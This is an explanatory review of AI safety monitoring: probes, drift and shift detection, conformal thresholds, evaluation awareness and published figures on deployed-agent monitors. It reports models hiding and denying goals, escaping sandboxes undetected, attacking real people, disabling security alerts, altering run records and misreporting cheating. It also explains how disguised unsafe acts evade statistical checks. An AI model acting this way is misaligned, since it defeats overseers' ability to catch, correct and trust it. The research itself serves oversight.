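The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, at the same false alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it serves free users. If so, the probe was working correctly, but a developer who had tested the model only as a free user would have found almost no sign of the hidden goal.

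### When the model changes

Some changes to a model hardly affect probes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) varied the numerical precision and the number of inputs processed together. Fewer than one in a thousand verdicts on users' prompts changed. During text generation, the same changes can lead the model to choose different words, and nearly all changed verdicts came from texts whose wording had changed.

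Fine-tuning is a more serious problem, but its effects depend on what the probe detects. Duan found that updates of all kinds substantially reduced the accuracy of 57% of probes for private information but only 8% of probes for requests that a model should refuse. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70. New probes trained on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the information was still in the activations, but the old probes no longer read it correctly.

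Duan also repaired old probes without new labels, by running the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model and finding a mapping **A** that turns the new activations **x** into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then receives **Ax** instead of **x**. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, although the two models used were small, with two and seven billion parameters. The repair restores only what the probe could recognise before.

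A probe can't normally move to a different model at all, because the two models' activations have different meanings and often different lengths. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each text by its distances from a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. If **g**(*x*) joins the activations from all layers for text *x*, and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the anchors, the probe receives

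**r**(*x*) = [angle(**g**(*x*), **g**(*a*₁)), …, angle(**g**(*x*), **g**(*a*ₖ))]

where angle(**u**, **v**) = arccos[(**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)]. This list has *k* numbers for every model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another after the new model has processed the anchors.

The probes kept much of their accuracy when only the model changed. The AUROC of probes that detect unsafe replies fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. For probes that predict whether a model will solve a math problem, it fell from 0.818 to 0.780.

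When the data changed but the model stayed the same, anchors also helped in mathematics but not in safety. On a change from the MATH dataset to the simpler GSM8K, anchored probes scored 0.753 and standard ones 0.630. For unsafe replies, anchored probes averaged 0.779 and standard ones 0.783. When both the model and the data changed, the mathematics probes scored 0.705, and the safety probes scored 0.651 in one direction and 0.796 in the other.

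Transfer sometimes failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe scored 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785. The activations therefore contained information that the transferred probe missed. Bakker and Louizos discovered this only because they had labelled examples from the new model, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

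### Probes and text readers on the same data

The Gemini study gives the fairest comparison, because probes and language models were tested on the same inputs. Long inputs were a problem for language models too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, far more than the rolling-window probe. But Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as that probe. The FIBS comparison also used the same runs for both kinds of monitor, but the text monitors had neither the agent's reasoning nor its secret instructions.

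Bakker and Louizos's safety results can't show whether a probe is better than a monitor that reads text, because the labels came from Llama Guard, which itself reads text. A probe that matched those labels perfectly would repeat every mistake Llama Guard made. The guards in the MOOD benchmark also can't be compared with the deception probes tested on role-play, because the two studies share no data.

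These experiments suggest that text monitors and probes have different weaknesses. A text monitor has little evidence to use when a lie looks exactly like an honest answer. A probe may catch that lie but miss a plainly worded harmful request because the input is too long or the model has since been fine-tuned.

Combining two monitors would be valuable if they missed different attacks, but their separate miss rates don't show how much the misses overlap. In the Gemini study, the rolling-window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and Flash missed 14%. If an alarm from either were enough to stop an attack, the pair would miss about 3.5% assuming their misses were independent, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 0% to 14% depending on the overlap. Finding it would require a count of the attacks that both missed.

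## Statistical checks that the system has left tested conditions

A monitor's measured miss rate applies to the mix of situations in its tests, so a developer needs to know when deployment departs from that mix. Because counting misses directly is slow, several methods instead check data the developer already has, such as the monitor's scores, for signs of a change.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

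The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far apart two collections of numbers are. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, applied it to classifiers that score prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The procedure has five steps:

1. Store the first *w* scores, here 100 or 200, as a fixed reference.
2. Keep the latest *w* scores in a sliding window.
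3. For every value *x*, calculate the share of reference scores at or below *x* and the share of window scores at or below *x*.
4. Find the largest difference between the two shares, *D*.
5. Raise an alarm if *D* exceeds a threshold.

If 90% of the reference scores but only 55% of the recent ones are below 0.1, *D* is at least 0.35.

Two samples of the same traffic also differ by chance, and every new input is another opportunity for a false alarm. To allow for this, Leong ran 50 streams without any shift, recorded the largest *D* in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. In one setup with a window of 100 inputs, the threshold was 0.29. Each new input changes *D* by at most 0.01 in a window of that size, so even an extreme shift usually takes a couple of dozen inputs to set off the alarm.

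The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 repetitions. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests. The test detected the shift in 86.8% of runs, with a mean delay of 39.7 inputs for a window of 100. It also raised alarms in the other 13.2%, but Leong did not count these false alarms as detections because they came too early or because a matching stream without a shift also raised one.

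These results provide little evidence about whether the test can detect a loss of accuracy. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so many alarms probably occurred because the classifier correctly gave harmful prompts higher scores. In one kind of shift, the alarm went off even though the software had cut 200 of the 300 texts so short that only harmless padding remained.

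False alarms are also a practical problem. Depending on the classifier, they occurred in 2% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams that had no shift. At those rates, a service that handles a million prompts a day would get roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily.

Production traffic also includes code, fiction and long conversations, which a classifier can score differently even when they are all harmless. When Leong tested one classifier on such a mixture, its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Real traffic may be even harder to classify, because Leong had removed harmless prompts that scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing.

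The window test is also poor at detecting small, persistent changes. In a simulation, it detected 80% of cases only when at least 20% of inputs were shifted. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a shift in 4% of inputs after about 930 inputs. But on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate approached 100% in one run and was 6.6% in another, and Leong did not establish why.

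### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal calibration uses past scores to choose an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) gives the version that limits how often the monitor misses unsafe acts. The developer collects the monitor's scores on *n* unsafe acts and chooses an acceptable miss rate δ. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is δ(*n* + 1) rounded down. The probability that a new unsafe act scores below the threshold is then at most δ.

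With 99 unsafe acts and a δ of 5%, *k* is 5. Suppose the fifth smallest score is 0.30. The next unsafe act brings the total to 100 scores, and its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. It falls below 0.30 only if it is one of the five lowest, which has a 5% chance.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Suppose the monitor scores 1% of plain dangerous deletions below 0.30, and 41% of those inside scripts. When nine in ten deletions are plain, it misses 5%, which meets the guarantee. If retraining raises the share inside scripts to half, as in the earlier deletion example, the miss rate rises to 21%. The new score is then more likely than any of the old ones to be among the lowest, so the scores are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

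Even without a shift, the 5% is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 acts, the true miss rate for a particular threshold can easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also describes a stricter method that keeps the error rate below the limit for all but a small, preset share of calibration sets.

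Their main experiments limited false alarms rather than misses. The false alarm limits held for monitors that detect harmful conversations, but a monitor built on Llama Guard never caught more than 80% of the unsafe conversations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) points out that controlling false alarms does not by itself limit misses.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists several ways exchangeability can fail for agents: the test cases may be hand-picked, the agent may change after calibration, or an adversary may choose inputs after learning what is in the calibration set. Testers usually choose planted unsafe acts by hand, so a threshold calibrated on those acts carries no guarantee for unsafe acts that an agent commits without being told to.

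If the new mix of inputs overlaps with the old one, a developer can try to repair the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble current traffic. Leong tried this with classifiers that output a set of possible labels, which should contain the true label 90% of the time. After a switch from harmless prompts to paraphrased harmful ones, the sets contained the true label only 18% to 40% of the time. Reweighting made almost no difference for three of the four classifiers. The statistical model that estimated the weights separated old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight. Compressing the data first largely solved this problem for two classifiers on another kind of shift, but Leong did not test this on paraphrases.

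A shift alarm doesn't restore the guarantee. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends a fresh calibration set after any update to the scoring model. That set can limit missed unsafe acts only if it contains new examples of them, which are much harder to collect than ordinary traffic.

### When the monitor and a learning system share scores

Exchangeability can also fail because of how the monitor is connected to the system. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast time series such as electricity use. A small learning component used recent errors to correct each model's forecasts, and a monitor used scores based on the same errors to detect harmful changes.

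The monitor works like a gambler who bets that each new score will be unusually high. Let *p* be roughly the share of earlier scores that are at least as high as the new one. If the scores are exchangeable, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

ε × *p*^(ε − 1)

where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.5, a *p* of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while a *p* of 0.81 multiplies it by about 0.56. The average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 5%, however long the monitor runs. A stake of 20 therefore sets off the alarm. (Han and colleagues averaged the stakes for 19 values of ε.)

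In a simulation whose underlying process never changed, at most about 3 of 60 runs should have raised an alarm. When the learning component estimated the noise in the data as it ran, all 60 did. The scores gradually rose as the estimate improved, and the monitor flagged the rise as a change in the data. With the estimate held fixed, only 1 to 3 runs raised an alarm.

Overlapping forecasts caused the same problem even without learning. Each forecast covered 96 steps and a new one began at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values used to score them. One high score was therefore usually followed by another. Overlap alone raised the number of runs with alarms from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee, as long as the scoring method did not learn.

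Sharing scores with a learner was only one cause of trouble on real data. The original models' errors set off the alarm in all 45 runs without a learner, because errors in real series follow patterns of their own. Removing the learner would therefore not have restored the guarantee.

The learner's corrections also hid real changes. After a sustained change in the data, a detector that used the original model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs within 960 steps. The same detector raised none when it used the errors of the corrected forecasts, because the learner adjusted to the change before errors could accumulate. This links the guarantee to structural independence, since the monitor did better with a signal that the learner could not alter. Developers who keep training an agent on its monitor's scores might cause a similar problem, but Han and colleagues tested only forecasting models.

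### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A detected shift may leave the monitor's accuracy unchanged. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often track shifts only because labels are late or missing, and that a shift does not show how the model's performance has changed.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that looks for disagreement between models. Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. When they disagree on new inputs, at least one of them is wrong, possibly the deployed model, whereas if they agree, the training data probably determined the answers.

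The developer trains a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible models. Software then draws a batch of *m* familiar inputs and *K* alternative models, and calculates how often each alternative disagrees with the deployed one:

disagreement of alternative *k* = (number of inputs on which the two differ) / *m*

The check records the highest of the *K* rates and repeats this on many batches. In deployment, it makes the same calculation on *m* unlabelled inputs and raises an alarm if the result is in, say, the top 10% of the recorded rates.

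Nguyen and colleagues prove error guarantees for an idealised version with two classes, assuming that the correct answer to any given input does not change. If a shift leaves every alternative's disagreement no higher than before, then

false alarm rate ≤ α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−*n*ε₀² + *d*))

Here α is the chosen false alarm rate, *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how complex the models can be, and ε₀ is a safety margin used in selecting the alternatives. O(…) means "up to a constant factor". With enough training data, the extra term is negligible.

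The detection guarantee depends on ξ, the largest increase in disagreement that the shift causes, and on ε, the error rate that the alternatives may have on familiar data. The number of deployment inputs needed grows roughly as 1 / (ξ − 2ε)², so halving ξ − 2ε quadruples the number needed. The guarantee also requires the highest disagreement on new inputs to exceed the highest on familiar ones. Otherwise the detection rate is on the order of α, however many inputs the developer collects.

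If the deployed model makes more errors, the correct rule disagrees with it more often, so at least one alternative will reveal the problem if the correct rule is among them. The theory does not establish the reverse, that more disagreement means more errors. For that direction, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the shift changes the probability of any group of inputs by at most κ, and they require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). But such a shift can raise disagreement by at most κ, so no real shift can meet this requirement. The guarantee against false alarms therefore doesn't cover a shift that increases disagreement without increasing errors.

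Experimental results are mixed. With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts in images of tissue from different hospitals, 74% in a set of everyday photographs and 69% in heart disease records, though the heart disease figure varied widely between repetitions. A model that predicted deaths among hospital patients barely changed in accuracy over the years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, its accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

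To use D3M on a safety monitor, a developer would need to compare the monitor with alternatives that do equally well on known unsafe acts but make different mistakes on new ones. D3M's alternatives differ only in the last layer, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how varied the alternatives can be. The five guards that Feng and colleagues combined gave such similar scores that disagreement among them would probably have revealed little about the failures they all missed.

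### Monitoring the assumptions of a safety proof

Engineers who have proved a system safe under stated assumptions can check those assumptions during operation. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) derives such checks from the proof. The monitor checks whether the model used in the proof could have produced successive measurements. For instance, if the model allows a quantity only to increase, a lower reading shows that the real system deviates from the model.

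As long as the measurements fit the model, the proof applies however often each situation occurs. If they do not, a simpler fallback controller takes over. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this works for a bad command, which the fallback can replace before it takes effect. A physical departure from the model is harder to correct, because the monitor detects it only afterward. For that case, they prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had acted when the departure began.

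Many assumptions can't be checked directly from noisy sensors. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore estimate the probability that each one holds and combine the estimates, for example by multiplying them. They also prove that

P(safe | assumptions fail) ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂

where *e*₁ limits the chance that the system is safe when its behaviour falls outside the model altogether, and *e*₂ limits that chance when its behaviour fits the model but violates the proof's assumptions. If *e*₁ is 5% and *e*₂ is 10%, at most 15% of runs with failed assumptions are safe. This bound therefore concerns unnecessary alarms. It shows that a failed assumption is a good reason to intervene, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous situations the monitor misses.

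Another of their theorems, more relevant to misses, shows that if the combined monitor never overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by more than *e*, it never overstates the probability of safety by more than *e*. This is because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as likely as the assumptions are to hold.

In practice, *e* can be large. Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. In both cases, multiplying the estimates overstated the chance of safety by up to about 18 percentage points on average over repeated tests, compared with 32 to 46 points for either estimate alone. These errors are also averages over a particular mix of situations, so the monitor of the assumptions can become unreliable when that mix changes.

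### Misses that the checks cannot detect

These methods can detect a shift only if it changes something they measure. Suppose an agent attempts one dangerous act per 10,000 tool calls, and a new version disguises these acts so well that the monitor's miss rate rises from 5% to 100%. The scores of at most one call in 10,000 change, so the *D* in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test changes by at most 0.0001, far below Leong's threshold of 0.29. Detecting a difference that small would take about 370 million calls in the window and as many in the reference, and the test would then also flag equally small harmless changes. D3M has the same problem, because so few calls barely change the overall disagreement rate.

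Statistical tests of the monitor's scores can detect a large change in traffic, which is a reason to retest the monitor. But a test that finds no change is very weak evidence that the miss rate has stayed the same. A developer can make the test more sensitive by applying it only to risky kinds of action, such as deleting files or publishing code, where unsafe acts make up a larger share. Even then, the test won't detect disguised unsafe acts if the monitor gives them the same scores as ordinary actions.

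The detector itself has also been tested only under some conditions. Developers can measure its false alarms on ordinary traffic, which is plentiful, as Leong did when recalibrating, but they can measure its detection rate only on shifts they have thought to create. The reweighting bound has the same gap for kinds of unsafe act that were not tested.

A detector that uses the monitor's scores may fail for the same reason as the monitor. Simple checks on the inputs don't depend on those scores. For example, the attention probe for Gemini missed long attacks that a limit on input length would have marked as untested. Developers can also record which tools, languages and model versions their tests covered, and send anything else for closer review.

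## Evidence from systems in use

Current models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Even a test that uses realistic requests and the same tools, languages and model version as deployment may therefore put a model in a state that ordinary use seldom produces. Records from deployed systems avoid this problem, but they contain little information about what the monitor missed.

### Models that recognise tests

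The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

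The 96% counts every run in which the possibility of a test came up. It doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it then acted differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes results in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 that come closer to showing whether the model acted differently. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found almost nothing in the card about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

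The true share could be higher still. Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. They may also know more about how Anthropic monitors them than researchers believe, which would weaken the argument that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

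OpenAI describes the same trend in *How we measure alignment*, which warns that the next generation of models may easily identify a test environment that seemed realistic to the last one. Inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and suspiciously convenient obstacles can reveal that an environment is a test. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6.2 report on tests of whether agents get around restrictions, mislead users or take destructive actions.

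### A change in behaviour or a change in misses

In the covariance formula, a model's recognising a test could change *a*, the chance that the model acts unsafely, or *b*, the chance that the monitor misses the unsafe act. Nearly all published measurements concern *a*.

The most careful study is Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), which compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a coding agent respects warnings it comes across. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gap as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

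The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. This is presumably because a model looking for planted instructions may treat a genuine warning as one. An experiment supports this explanation. Stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised success and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

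Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result shows that a developer can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every model behaves better when it recognises a test. The test was useful for ranking models, though, because models that scored better on it tended to do better in real use.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 may, as one would expect, take fewer shortcuts when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a programming task with a tempting shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and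 peralice calls the findings very tentative.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They suggest that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, but they give no miss rate. A monitor that reads the reasoning might accept the excuse, which would change *b*.

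One of AISI's tests provides some evidence about misses. Models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out ended in an escape without an alarm, according to 凤凰网. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45) ended in an undetected escape. The 45% figure is closer to a measure of the monitor because it leaves out the model's refusals.

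Even so, the 45% is the share of all attempts that escaped undetected, and some attempts may have failed to escape, so the monitor's miss rate could be higher. It would have missed 45% of escapes if every attempt had succeeded, but 90% if only half had. The rise from under 15% could therefore reflect greater skill at escaping as well as at avoiding alarms. AISI also tested a version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations.

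If a monitored model detects that it is being tested, the effect on the monitor's results depends on where the unsafe acts come from. If testers replay a stored transcript, the model can't react to the test. If they have the model produce the acts, it may hide them less than it would in real use because it infers that nothing is at stake, which would make the monitor look better than it is. The model may also produce too few unsafe acts for testers to count.

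### Tests built from real traffic

One response is to start from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers applied the same grading to real traffic to check their forecasts.

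To check whether these simulations were recognisable, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each one came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for the traditional tests, largely because those contained obvious signs such as exam-style questions. These figures measure how recognisable the transcripts were to a model asked to judge them. The model that wrote the replies spontaneously mentioned an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming.

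The forecasts were useful but rough. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's sets of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change was no less accurate on average, because many rates had hardly changed.

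The simulation's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect copy of that software, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked for mattered less than the software differences.

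Coding agents are harder to simulate, because their tools act on files and servers that may have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' responses, and gave it the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only network access. Another model then mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked those aids. Business Standard reports that Anthropic also bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts. OpenAI cautions that models may come to recognise these tests too as they get better at noticing faults in simulated tool responses.

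These forecasts all estimate how often a model misbehaves. They don't validate the graders, because the forecast and the outcome were both measured with the same graders. If a grader missed 60% of some kind of misbehaviour both before and after release, the forecast could still match the outcome, even though both figures would be far too low. A developer could measure a monitor's misses by running it on simulated sessions, but somebody would still have to find the unsafe acts that it didn't flag.

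### What companies publish about deployed monitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor the AI agents they use internally. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what the two companies have published about this monitoring. GovAI knows of no other developer that has published such information. Much of the monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted. A monitor model reads transcripts of the agents' work and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers then examine these and decide what to do.

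Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. Anthropic publishes the share of these transcripts that its monitor flags. This figure doesn't account for later filters, which can discard a flagged transcript before any human sees it.

Suppose the monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, the filters keep 70% of the flagged ones, and reviewers recognise 80% of those they receive as serious. The complete system then catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. If the company monitors only 80% of its agents' work and attacks are equally common in the rest, the system catches about 40% of all attacks. These rates can be multiplied, unlike those in the argument from independence, because each is measured only on the attacks that the previous stage passed on. GovAI recommends that companies publish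 the share of their models' output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate.

The last share may be lower than expected. When peralice first skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because the model's account of its work sounded honest. The model had said that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code. A closer look showed that this was false, so a reviewer who only skimmed the runs would have dismissed a correct alarm.

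Even a complete set of these shares would describe only synthetic attacks. As with any planted unsafe acts, the results carry over to deployment only if the attacks resemble what a model would really do, and GovAI also recommends making them realistic. Its fifth recommendation is to report how long detection takes. An offline monitor that flags a leak a week later, after the data has gone, still counts as a success in a test of coverage.

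Monitoring can also fail in parts of the system that these tests don't examine. One of OpenAI's agents disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. Even if the monitor had judged every transcript correctly, its alarms would not have arrived. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have also tried to alter records of their own runs, although they were open about this in their reasoning. Testing a monitor on finished transcripts doesn't check whether the transcripts it gets in deployment are complete or whether anyone receives its alarms.

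### Agreement with employees' reports

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This comparison uses real misbehaviour, which is a considerable advantage over testing with synthetic attacks. But GovAI objects that the comparison is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

The comparison resembles a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of all fish that they caught the first time. Here, the cases the monitor flagged are the first catch, and the cases employees reported are the second. If the monitor had flagged every case the employees reported, the method would estimate its coverage at 100%.

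The estimate is right only if the cases that employees notice are no easier for the monitor than other cases. Suppose agents commit 100 serious unsafe acts, of which 30 are obvious and 70 subtle. The monitor catches all 30 obvious acts and 10 of the subtle ones. Employees notice 15 of the obvious acts and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flagged all 15 acts that employees noticed, so its apparent miss rate is zero, but it missed 60 of the 100 acts. The employees' failures are not independent of the monitor's, the same problem that can arise between a monitor and the system it monitors. Both tend to miss subtle acts, so their agreement is little evidence about what they both overlook.

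Fifteen reports are also too few to show that the miss rate is low. Even if the cases had been a random sample of all unsafe acts, catching all 15 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 18%.

### The missing denominator

The monitor in this example flagged 40 unsafe acts, which is the kind of number that a company can easily count and publish. It doesn't determine the miss rate, because

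miss rate = missed acts / (caught acts + missed acts)

and nobody knows how many acts the monitor missed. If it missed 2, the total was 42 and the miss rate was about 5%. If it missed 60, the total was 100 and the miss rate was 60%. Both are consistent with the same 40 incidents and the same record in every other respect.

Changes in the number of flags are just as ambiguous, as with the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Blocking actions makes the record even harder to interpret because, as OpenAI notes, it limits what the company can learn about how the model would have behaved without the safeguards.

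In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. A language model serves as the monitor. It reads each run, including the tested model's reasoning, and labels the steps that involve cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated its miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor may miss other cases, AISI presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

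With the error rates in hand, one can go further and correct the count. The monitor flags some of the runs that contain cheating and, wrongly, a few that don't. If *t* is the true share of runs with cheating, then

flagged share = coverage × *t* + false alarm rate × (1 − *t*)

and therefore

*t* = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (coverage − false alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor flags 10% of runs and has a false alarm rate of 1%. If its coverage is 90%, the true share is 10.1%, barely above the 10% flagged. If its coverage is really 45%, the true share is 20.5%. The formula also shows why AISI had to remove false alarms first. With 90% coverage and a 5% false alarm rate, the true share would be only 5.9%, so the 10% would be an overestimate instead of a lower bound.

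The correction depends on the accuracy of the coverage figure, and AISI's figure comes from cases that people had already found. If these were mostly blatant, the monitor's coverage of the rest could be much lower. Cheating can also be hard to spot from what a model writes. The models often did not mention it in their reasoning, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and knows of no successful cheating in them, but it limits this claim to cheating it has been able to detect.

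One case shows that a second safeguard can catch what a monitor might miss. AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert that didn't depend on the model's transcript. Such alerts are closer to an independent check than employees who read the same transcripts as the monitor, but they cover only actions that touch protected systems.

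### What official reports find lacking

Workshop participants quoted in the March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues knew of no trusted standards for monitoring deployed systems. One asked whether anyone had assessed commercial monitoring tools. Another said that measuring and recording uncertainty in monitoring is "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." Participants were also unsure what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly.

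The workshop participants' complaints about incident reports are directly relevant to the denominator. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and one participant remarked that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Incidents that reach the news are likely to be easy to see, so these databases probably under-represent the subtle failures that monitors also miss. The workshops took place in 2025, before companies relied on agents as much as they do now, but GovAI's findings suggest that usable figures are still lacking.

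For the AISI report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations. They identified more than twenty ways in which current methods of overseeing models could degrade. For example, models might stop reasoning in readable text or store their memories in a form that people can't read. Monitoring actions alone would still catch obviously harmful acts, but they judge this insufficient. They regard methods that read activations as a promising fallback, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

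The experts disagreed about how much to trust planted temptations, the scenarios that testers design to draw out bad behaviour. They also disagreed about whether monitoring actions and being able to block or reverse them would be enough to prevent harm. These were judgements about the future, and some of the evidence is now available. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they track are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

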